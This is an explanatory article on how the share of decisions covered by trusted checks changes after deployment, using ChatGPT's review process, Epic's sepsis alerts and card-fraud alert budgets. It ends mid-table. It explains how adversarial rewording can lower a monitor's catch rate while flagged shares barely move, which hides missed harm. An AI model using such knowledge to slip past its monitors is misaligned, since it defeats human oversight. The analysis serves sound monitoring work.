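# How the share of AI decisions under trusted control changes after deployment

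## What the share measures and why it moves

Companies that run AI systems rarely leave every decision to the main model. For some decisions, they rely more on a filter that blocks certain outputs, a classifier (a program that scores each case for risk), a fixed rule, a weaker model, or a person. Whatever they rely on more than the main model for a decision is that decision's trusted handler. The arrangement is older than chatbots. Hospital software scores patients for the risk of a dangerous infection, and a nurse looks at the high scores. Banks score card payments and send the suspicious ones to investigators.

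The share is the fraction of decisions that the trusted handler actually covers. An operator can measure it before release on whatever test traffic it has, but the share changes after release as new kinds of users arrive, people ask for different things, adversaries learn what gets through, reviewers quit and engineers change settings. Operators tend to describe the arrangement as a standing promise, such as "risky requests go to a person", and the wording of that promise can stay the same while the share changes.

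In August 2025, OpenAI made a promise of this kind about its chatbot ChatGPT. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers. They can ban accounts and may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Eight months later, OpenAI repeated the promise in more detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026): automated tools flag accounts and conversations, trained staff assess the flagged ones in context, and a "limited subset" gets a deeper investigation.

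Nobody outside OpenAI can work out what fraction of cases the promise covered a year later. On October 30, 2026, the company disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no number of users or conversations behind the figure and no earlier quarter to compare it with. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not listed the metrics. Even with a full set of counts, someone would still have to choose the numerator and denominator.

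### Screened, diverted and caught

The screened share is the fraction of decisions that a trusted handler looks at, whether or not it then acts. The diverted share, usually much smaller, is the fraction of decisions that a check flags and the operator then blocks, escalates or hands to a trusted handler, which may be a less capable model (a fallback). Both are fractions of all decisions, whereas the catch rate is the fraction of *harmful* cases that the check stops. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate.

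Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. A classifier that the operator trusts scores every request, so the screened share is 100%. It flags 20,000 and the operator blocks them, so the diverted share is 2%. If 3,000 of the blocked requests were harmful and the other 17,000 were harmless (false positives), the catch rate is 30%, and 7,000 harmful requests get through each day. A classifier that caught 9,000 of the 10,000 could have the same screened and diverted shares, so the catch rate can't be worked out from those two figures.

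Operators can calculate the screened and diverted shares from their own logs. The catch rate also requires an estimate of the harmful cases that nobody flagged, which the logs don't mark. Making that estimate usually takes a random audit, a review of randomly drawn cases that includes ones no check flagged. This extra work is probably a large part of why companies publish volumes far more often than catch rates.

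The share also depends on which handlers count as trusted. In the process OpenAI described in April 2026, automated tools flag conversations, staff assess the flagged ones, and the most serious cases get a closer investigation. The screened share may be close to 100% if the tools count as trusted, but if only people count, it shrinks to whatever the tools pass on. OpenAI gave no fraction for any stage. Detection rates also multiply across stages, because staff can dismiss a flagged conversation as low risk. If the tools flag 90% of harmful conversations and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the two stages together stop 72%.

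The timing of review also matters. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. If a reviewer opens a conversation a week after the event, it counts toward the screened share but does not raise the catch rate.

### Actions, sessions and users

The share depends on whether it is measured per action, per session or per user. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. If flags are independent of one another, a 50-action session has about a 95.1% chance (0.999^50) of containing no flags, so 4.9% of sessions contain at least one. For 200-action sessions, the figure is 18%. Among users who run twenty 50-action sessions in a month, or 1,000 actions, 63% will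 have at least one flag.

The same classifier therefore supports both "we flag one action in a thousand" and "we flag most of our regular users every month". The session share also rises as sessions get longer, which is a problem for a promise that should hold over time. If agents become able to work longer without help and the typical session grows from 50 actions to 200, the session share nearly quadruples while the action share stays at 0.1%.

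The 4.9% figure relies on the strong assumption that flags are independent. Flags tend to cluster, because a session that touches on malware at one step will probably touch on it at the next. At 0.1% per action, a 50-action session has 0.05 flags on average. If every flagged session has five flags, only 1% of sessions are flagged. The independent figure is close to the maximum of 5%, which would occur only if no session had more than one flag. An operator that makes a promise about sessions therefore has to count sessions, because an estimate based on the per-action rate could be off by a factor of five.

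Harm can also be counted in different units. OpenAI noted that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern across one long conversation, or several, is more worrying. A check that reads messages one at a time may miss that pattern. OpenAI cited one such case as evidence that its referrals help. According to Rijo, it involved a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The case counts as one referral but could count as hundreds of messages, most of which might look harmless.

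### When the mix of traffic changes

Most services handle several kinds of request, and a classifier will flag some kinds far more often than others. The overall share is a weighted average:

overall share = sum over groups of (group's weight in traffic × share within the group)

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of chat requests and 6% of coding requests, perhaps because ordinary programming can look like hacking. When coding is 20% of traffic, the overall share flagged is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0%. A year later, coding is half of traffic, and the overall share is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%. The share has risen by three quarters, although the classifier is the same and a given request is as likely to be flagged as before. This is a mix change, in which the overall share moves only because one group grew relative to another.

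Demographers ran into this long ago with death rates, since a town can have a higher death rate than its neighbour merely because its people are older. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference in two. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write it out:

- weight part = sum over groups of (change in the group's weight × average of its old and new rates)
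- rate part = sum over groups of (change in the group's rate × average of its old and new weights)

The parts add up exactly to the total change. In the example, the weight part is −0.3 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 1.5 percentage points and the rate part is zero, so the weight part accounts for the whole rise.

The method is more useful when the mix of traffic and the flag rates change at once. Suppose coding grows from 20% to 50% of traffic as before, but the classifier now flags 3% of coding requests instead of 6%. The overall share is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2.0%, the same as at the start, so someone watching only that figure would miss both changes. Kitagawa's split shows them as a weight part of +1.05 points and a rate part of −1.05 points. The lower flag rate for coding requests might be fine (fewer false alarms) or very bad.

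Using averages is a convention, and the sizes of the parts depend on it. At the old rates, the growth of coding alone would have added 1.5 points. At the old mix, the lower coding rate alone would have removed 0.6 points. The remaining 0.9 points of reduction come from the interaction of the two changes, since the rate fell in a group that was growing. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports this interaction separately, whereas with averages each part includes half of it.

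The method suits AI services because it needs only group weights and group rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can apply it without individual records, which helps where privacy is a concern. A chatbot company could publish these two columns of percentages each quarter and let outsiders apply the method without exposing anyone's conversations.

The result depends on the choice of groups. An apparent drop in the rate within coding may itself be a mix change, if harmless edits to web pages grew faster than security work. Prithwis Das Gupta's 1993 manual for the U.S. Census Bureau, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, extends the approach to any number of factors and populations. Das Gupta also warns that a person's race might strongly predict poverty in a regression, while the change in racial composition between two years explains little of the change in the poverty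 rate. Likewise, the type of request may be the best available predictor of a flag, but it explains none of the movement in the share if the mix has held steady.

The catch rate is also a weighted average, but its weights are each group's share of *harmful* cases. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Suppose a check stops 90% of harmful cases in short conversations and 60% in long ones. If the check stays the same but long conversations rise from 10% to 40% of harmful cases, the overall catch rate falls from 87% to 78%.

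### When adversaries adapt

Within a single group, flags come from harmful cases that the classifier gets right and harmless cases that it gets wrong. Call the fraction of all cases that are harmful the base rate, and the fraction of harmless cases that the classifier flags the false positive rate. Then

flagged share = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Here, a harmful case counts as stopped if the classifier flags it. The operator diverts every flagged case, so the flagged share and the diverted share are equal. Epidemiologists use the same equation for the fraction of people who test positive for a disease, with sensitivity in place of the catch rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation.

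With a base rate of 1%, a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the flagged share is 0.90% + 1.98% = 2.88%. More than two thirds of the flags are false because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If adversaries then find wordings that the classifier doesn't recognise, and the catch rate falls to 50%, the flagged share drops to 2.48%. The harm that gets through rises fivefold, from 0.1% of traffic to 0.5%. Someone watching the flagged share could mistake the 0.4-point dip for normal weekly variation, or even for good news, since fewer users are blocked.

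The table works out this case and some variations on it. All the inputs are invented.

| Situation | Base rate | Catch rate | False positive rate | Flagged share | Harmful among flagged | Missed harm, as share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.88% | 31% | 0.10% |
| Adversaries adapt | 1% | 50% | 2% | 2.48% | 20% | 0.50% |
| Harmful requests become rarer | 0.55% | 90% | 2% | 2.48% | 20% | 0.06% |
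| Harmful requests double | 2% | 90% | 2% | 3.76% | 48% | 0.20% |
| Operator flags more readily | 1% | 95% | 5% | 5.90% | 16% | 0.05% |
| Adversaries adapt and false positives rise | 1% | 50% | 2.4% | 2.88% | 17% | 0.50% |

Losing 40 points of catch rate changes the flagged share only slightly because the formula multiplies the catch rate by the base rate, here 1%, and the false positive rate by 99%. When harm is rare, the flagged share mostly measures false positives. In the bottom row, a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 2.4% offsets the effect of the adversaries and returns the share to its value at release.

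It is possible to run the formula backwards and estimate how much harm there is from how much the classifier flags:

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With the figures at release it gives 0.88% / 88% = 1%, as it should. But it needs the catch rate as it is *now*. An operator who observes 2.48% and still believes in a 90% catch rate will compute 0.48% / 88%, or about 0.55%, and conclude that harmful traffic has almost halved. In fact the harm getting through has gone up fivefold. (When the catch rate equals the false positive rate the estimator fails altogether, since the denominator is zero: a check that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often carries no information about how many of each there are.)

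Reviewers cannot tell from flagged cases alone whether adversaries have adapted or harmful requests have become rarer; they also need to check cases the classifier did not flag. From the flagged cases, they can measure the fraction that are truly harmful, which medical statisticians call the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as the first term of the flagged-share formula divided by the whole. This fraction falls from 31% to 20% when adversaries adapt, a much more noticeable change than the one in the flagged share, but it also falls to 20% when harmful requests become rarer. The table's two rows are identical in everything an operator can learn from flagged cases, even with perfect reviewers, but missed harm differs by a factor of about nine.

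### Thresholds, staff, settings, versions and faults

Some changes in the share come from the operator, most directly when it moves the threshold, the score above which a classifier flags a case. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate, as in the table's row for an operator that flags more readily. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked, and that it was tuning the thresholds. Shares from before and after such a change are hard to compare unless the operator publishes the date and size of the change or reruns the old setting on new traffic.

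Staffing changes the share more slowly. Reviewers who can examine 2,000 cases a day cover 2% of a service with 100,000 daily requests. If traffic grows to 400,000 and nobody hires, they cover 0.5%. A classifier that still flagged 2% of requests would send them 8,000 cases a day. Either 6,000 of those would go unread, or someone would raise the threshold until reviewers could keep up. The number of flagged cases that reviewers can examine in a given period is their alert budget, and card fraud teams plan their operations around it.

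Settings differ between users. OpenAI says ChatGPT's automatic blocking is stricter for minors and for people who have not logged in, so the diverted share depends partly on how many people log in. Users can also sometimes take decisions away from the trusted handler, for instance by switching off a coding agent's approval prompts when they tire of approving every command.

A new version of the main model can change the share even if the check stays the same. This is easiest to see when a classifier reads the model's answers, so the cases are answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. If the base rate in the worked example fell by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, the flagged share would fall from 2.88% to 2.66% with the same users and classifier. This decline would reflect a real improvement, and it is about half the size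 of the one the adversaries caused.

Software faults can also change the share. When a check crashes or takes too long, the surrounding program must either let the request through or hold it. If it holds requests, the diverted share jumps and users complain within minutes. If it lets them through, the screened share falls and the flags stop. An operator that records only flags can't tell this kind of outage from a period with little to flag, so it also needs to count the checks that ran.

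### Drift in inputs and drift in what counts as harmful

Machine-learning researchers call changes in the cases themselves concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reviews over 130 publications on it and defines it as any change over time in the joint distribution of X, the features of a case (its wording, its length, the user's history), and y, its label (here, harmful or harmless). The joint probability P(X, y) equals P(X) × P(y | X), which is how common each sort of case is times the chance that a case of that sort has label y. Drift can come from a change in either factor or both.

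Input drift is a change in P(X) alone, such as the growth of coding requests. Lu and colleagues note that researchers also call this virtual drift, because the correct boundary between the classes doesn't move. The classifier may still get worse, because its own boundary only approximates the correct one, probably poorly in regions where it had few training examples, and the new traffic may fall in those regions.

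When P(y | X) changes, the correct label for the same case changes. An operator can cause this by changing a rule. OpenAI announced in October 2026, as Rijo reports, that ChatGPT would withhold practical details about weapons from users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. On the day the rule takes effect, the same question from the same teenager changes from allowed to disallowed. Events in the world can also change the label. Requests for code that sends a certain odd message to a web server are harmless until someone discovers that the message crashes hospital systems.

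A fixed classifier computes its score from X alone, so it flags the same fraction of an unchanged stream of requests. If the only drift is in what counts as harmful, the screened and diverted shares therefore stay the same, and monitoring them won't reveal a fall in the catch rate, however large.

A change in the base rate alone is called prior probability shift, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines as a change in P(y) while P(X | y) stays fixed. Here, harmful requests become more or less common but look the same as before. The catch rate and the false positive rate therefore stay constant, and inverting the flagged-share formula gives the correct base rate. But when harmful requests double in the table, the chance that a flagged case is harmful rises from 31% to 48%. Adversaries who reword their requests break the assumption that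 P(X | y) stays fixed, because they change what harmful requests look like. In the terms of Lu and colleagues, this is usually a mixture, since new wordings appear in the traffic and some wordings that used to be innocent no longer are.

Drift also differs in speed, and the survey distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A product launch can cause sudden drift by changing the traffic overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while before the new one takes over, whereas incremental drift passes through intermediate patterns that match neither. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern. Homework questions, for example, presumably return with the school year, so a threshold that an operator sets on July's traffic may not suit September's.

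The largest family of detection methods that Lu and colleagues describe tracks a classifier's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate changes by more than chance would explain. These methods need correct labels for recent cases, and an operator that labels only the cases its classifier flagged will find false positives but never the cases the classifier missed.

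## Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals when the patients changed

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that causes organs to start failing. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis, so hospitals use software to flag patients who may be developing it. In the US, much of this software comes from Epic Systems, which also sells hospitals their electronic record systems. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In spring 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, the model's alerts rose sharply in hospitals that had a third fewer patients than before.

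### From score to alert

The model gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes from the patient's record. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold (6 at Michigan, 5 or 6 at many other hospitals), the software alerts a clinician, who decides whether to order tests or start treatment.

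The clinician is the trusted handler here. Nurses and doctors already look after every inpatient, so an alert adds an extra look. The diverted share is the fraction of patients who have an alert. A hospital controls the alert threshold but not the share, which also depends on which patients it has at the time.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected sepsis model scores from four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St. Louis, between November 3, 2019 and April 25, 2020. They aligned the weeks by the first COVID-19 case and applied a threshold of 6 everywhere. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, so dividing alerts by patients gives the fraction of patients with an alert on a typical day.

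| Start of week, in days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The main comparison is between the weeks at −21 and 21 days. The number of patients fell by 35%, but total alerts rose by 43% and the fraction of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

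The last two figures differ because the fraction is alerts divided by patients. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the fraction rose by a factor of 1.43 / 0.65, or about 2.2. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the fraction would still have risen to 953 / 6,634, or 14.4%. This would happen if the only change was that patients without alerts went home, and cancelling elective surgery probably has a similar effect. So about 5 points of the 11-point rise come from the fall in patients, and about 6 points from the 410 extra alerts a day.

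The weekly figures show that the number of patients fell before most of the rise in alerts. In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and the hospitals together gained only about 120 alerts a day. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients barely changed, but the hospitals gained another 460 alerts a day, which made this period much worse than the first for the nurses answering them. Someone tracking only the fraction would have seen a smooth climb from 9% to 23% across both periods.

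The rise was also uneven. It showed up at most of the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more.

### Sicker patients or worse alerts

The original model was a regression with fixed coefficients, so the same measurements gave the same score in April as in January. Wong and colleagues also held the threshold fixed. The patients changed, and Wong and colleagues write that cancelled surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the rise in the fraction.

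COVID patients could account for all 410 extra alerts. The starting point is 6,634 patients with a 14.4% alert rate. If COVID patients triggered alerts half the time (an invented figure), each one who replaced another patient would add about 0.36 alerts, so roughly 1,150 of them, or 17% of the beds, would be enough. This seems plausible for the first wave, when more than a quarter of COVID inpatients needed intensive care at some point or died, according to earlier research the study cites.

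But a change in the mix of patients can explain every extra alert, and that still doesn't show whether the alerts were any good. A fever that used to suggest bacterial sepsis could now just mean COVID, and the model would produce the same alerts either way. Finding out requires a diagnosis for each patient, and the study did not evaluate accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because hospitals built their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, and a patient who is dangerously ill with a virus may need different urgent care.

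The two explanations also overlap, because the model seems to be worse at telling sick patients apart. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. A hospital that gets sicker patients should therefore expect more alerts and less reliable ones, even if a fever is as strong a sign of sepsis as it was before.

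### Michigan switches the alerts off

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable", in the words of Karandeep Singh, who headed its committee on clinical AI. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID inpatient.

Singh is an author of both published explanations. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes the alerts as spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. It says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. Four months later, Wong and colleagues wrote only that dataset shift could have caused the increase, and added that even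 accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. The later explanation is easier to defend, since neither publication gives an accuracy figure for that spring.

The decision cut Michigan's diverted share to zero at about the time the fraction of patients scoring above the threshold was surging. Michigan could have raised the threshold instead and accepted more missed cases. Nurses' complaints prompted the shutdown. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to have both automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs and an easy way for front-line staff to report that something looks wrong.

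### What the alerts caught before the pandemic

How much patients lost when the alerts stopped depends on how many cases the alerts had been catching. Michigan researchers studied this in 38,455 hospital stays from before COVID, between December 2018 and October 2019, for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

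At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The 18% is a share of whole stays, so it isn't comparable to the 9% in the 24-hospital study, which is a share of patients on a single day. The counts imply that about 840 of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports this as a 12% chance of sepsis after an alert, or eight patients to evaluate for each case found.

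The 33% catch rate overstates how much the alerts helped, because clinicians had often spotted the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Nobody measured the model's performance in April 2020, but if it was no better then, switching it off probably harmed fewer patients than a headline like "sepsis alerts disabled" would suggest.

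Epic disputed the validation, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a case. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted. Singh objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

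### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version performed better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it to predict sepsis in real time, and over 100 still used the original.

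To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. At that same catch rate, the flagged-share formula, using the study's sepsis rates and false positive rates, gives about 19% of visits flagged at Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Michigan's 19% is close to the 18% of stays that the original model flagged there while catching only a third of cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different kinds of visits, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

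False alarms remain the main problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of visits, and only 11% of those flagged had sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.90 in emergency departments to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so the model still has more trouble with sicker patients. The study found no drift in accuracy between March and August 2024, which is reassuring for ordinary periods but doesn't show whether accuracy would hold through another spring like 2020.

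The burden looks heavier still when scores are counted rather than patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version not tuned to local patients at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. The study found 6 false alerts for every true one when it counted each hospital stay once, and 24 for every true one when it checked each stay hour by hour and counted a high score as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours.

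### What clinicians do with more alerts

An alert counts toward the diverted share even if the nurse closes it unread. Wong and colleagues had no data on how clinicians responded in 2020, so evidence on alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less as alerts accumulate, has to come from other sources.

The most detailed numbers are from primary care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders, for things like vaccines and cancer screening, that 112 clinicians in and around New York City received. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If the additional reminders caused this drop, and it were the same at every level, the number accepted per visit would peak when clinicians received around three, and a fourth would reduce the total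 accepted. The median clinician was already getting 3.2. But the comparison is mostly between clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways.

Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-point rise in the proportion of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually came to ignore newly introduced reminders. Some of these results conflict with other research they cite. A systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them, and in another study, responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

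Sepsis alerts can get good responses when there are few of them. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a different model, COMPOSER, generated 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses closed about 6% without acknowledging them, and this share stayed steady for five months. By contrast, *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* reports that intensive-care staff acknowledged 3% of the sepsis alerts in their record system. They acknowledged 51% of simulated alerts sent by text page, typically within two minutes, so indifference to sepsis doesn't explain the low figure.

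Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, and removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month made no significant difference to what they prescribed.

Muting repeat alerts is riskier for sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the hour-by-hour AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting hides the later, correct alert.

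## Card fraud teams with a fixed number of investigators

When Michigan's patients changed in 2020, sepsis alerts rose until nurses could no longer keep up. Card fraud teams avoid this by deciding in advance how many alerts they can check in a day. Their workload stays constant, so the share of payments that a person reviews falls as payments grow.

### From payment to investigator

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one that their industrial partner runs. It has five layers:

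1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, and declines payments that fail.
2. Blocking rules decline obvious frauds on the spot. A rule might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website. Investigators write these rules and keep them narrow, because every false positive is a customer whose card doesn't work.
3. Scoring rules, also written by investigators, rate the payments that got through. One might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made within an hour of another on a different continent.
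4. A classifier estimates each payment's probability of fraud from its details and the cardholder's past spending.
5. Investigators take the payments with the highest scores, phone the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. If they find fraud, they block the card.

Only the first two layers can stop a payment. The other layers work on payments that have already gone through, so an investigator who confirms a fraud protects the card's later payments.

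Most payments never lead to a phone call. Some cardholders notice a payment they didn't make and dispute it, sometimes weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the bank records it as genuine.

### The alert budget

A fraud team's alert budget is the number of payments it can review each day. The share it reviews is that budget divided by the day's total payments. With a budget of 10,000, growth from 1 million to 3 million payments a day cuts the reviewed share from 1% to 0.33%, although nobody decided to review less.

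The effect on fraud depends on how well the classifier ranks payments. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the top 1% of scores contains 60% of the frauds, and the top third of a percent contains 40%. (These figures are invented, apart from the fraud rate, which is realistic.)

| | 1 million payments a day | 3 million payments a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share reviewed | 1% | 0.33% |
| Frauds | 2,000 | 6,000 |
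| Frauds that investigators find | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Fraudulent among reviewed | 12% | 24% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Frauds missed | 800 | 3,600 |

Missed frauds have risen 4.5-fold on three times the traffic, though the change looks like progress to the investigators because twice as many of their calls uncover a fraud. The classifier is the same, but the effective threshold has gone up because the 10,000th highest score out of 3 million is higher than the 10,000th highest out of 1 million.

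Getting back to 1% would take 30,000 reviews a day. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes, for illustration, 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, or 18 alerts per analyst per day. At that rate, the bank would have to increase its investigators from about 560 to about 1,670.

A team that is large enough on average can also be too small at the busiest hours. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the transfer goes through if no analyst reaches it in time. Under a fixed alert rule, 52% of alerts expired this way when analysts were spread evenly over the day. Scheduling the same staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut that to 2%.

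The two rosters can have the same diverted share but different catch rates. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that an analyst who reviews a scam stops it 55% of the time. If scams expire as often as other alerts, analysts stop 54% of flagged scams with the better roster and 26% with the even roster.

### Review rates at online merchants

Online merchants also review suspicious orders by hand, and the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, tracks how many in its *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). Visa's payments business co-sponsored the survey of 1,278 merchants. On average, merchants said that people screened 25% of their orders in the 2024 survey, 23% in 2025 and 21% in 2026. These averages give small and large merchants equal weight, so the share of all orders screened by people could be quite different.

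Part of the latest decline in manual review comes from a change in which merchants answered the survey. The 2026 survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America, where manual review is less common, and fewer from North America and Asia-Pacific. A Kitagawa decomposition, weighted by the regional makeup of the whole sample, attributes about 0.6 percentage points of the drop to the change in regional makeup and 1.2 points to lower rates within regions. Manual review fell in three of the four regions and rose from 24% to 26% in Asia-Pacific.

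The council's own members, mostly large merchants, reported a rise from 3% to 8%, though only about 50 of them answered. The survey doesn't show whether merchants chose to review less or ran out of reviewers. But 52% of fraud professionals expected spending on staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years, so orders will probably grow faster than review teams.

### Fresh labels and late labels

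A fraud classifier needs recent labelled examples to keep up with new kinds of fraud. Investigators' labels, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call feedbacks, arrive the same day but cover only a small fraction of payments, nearly all from cards that looked suspicious. Nearly all payments get their labels later, when a cardholder disputes them or the waiting period runs out, so these labels describe the fraud of a week or a month ago.

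The obvious approach is to pool all the labels and train one classifier. But in the larger of the two datasets that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, eight days of late labels covered about 1.5 million payments, while 15 days of feedback came from only 1,500 checked cards. Old and mostly genuine payments would swamp the feedback. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore treat the two samples as different problems and train a classifier on each:

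- feedback classifier: trained on recent payments from the cards that investigators checked in the last Q days
- delayed classifier: trained on all payments from M consecutive days, the latest of them δ days ago, where δ is the time that labels take to arrive
- combined score = α × (feedback classifier's fraud probability) + (1 − α) × (delayed classifier's fraud probability)

In the main experiments, δ is 7, M is 8, Q is 15 and α is 0.5, so the combined score is a plain average. Each classifier is a random forest that averages the outputs of 100 decision trees. Because frauds are rare, each tree trains on a balanced sample that leaves out most genuine payments. The bank retrains both classifiers every day and ranks the next day's payments by the combined score. Investigators check the top k, and their answers go into the next round of feedback.

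Averaging is a strict filter here because there are so many payments and so few checks that only scores close to 1 lead to a call. If the cutoff is 0.95, a payment needs at least 0.9 from both classifiers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also picked the best α for each day with hindsight. These values averaged about 0.52 and barely improved the results.

### Measuring the day's alerts

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judge a classifier by what investigators find:

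- alert precision = frauds among the k payments with the highest scores / k
- card precision = compromised cards among the k cards checked / k

Card precision is closer to investigators' actual work, since one phone call settles all of a card's recent payments. On a quiet day, fewer than k cards may be compromised, so even a perfect classifier can't reach 100%. A normalised version divides card precision by the highest value possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 compromised ones, card precision is 40% and the normalised figure is 80%. On such days, the normalised figure is also the catch rate for cards, but the bank can calculate it only after the late labels arrive.

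The data came from more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They cover two periods, September 2013 to January 2014 and August 2014 to May 2015. The experiments assumed that investigators check 100 cards a day, while the second period had about 185,000 payments a day. These are the average results for that period:

| Training data | Alert precision | Card precision | AUC |
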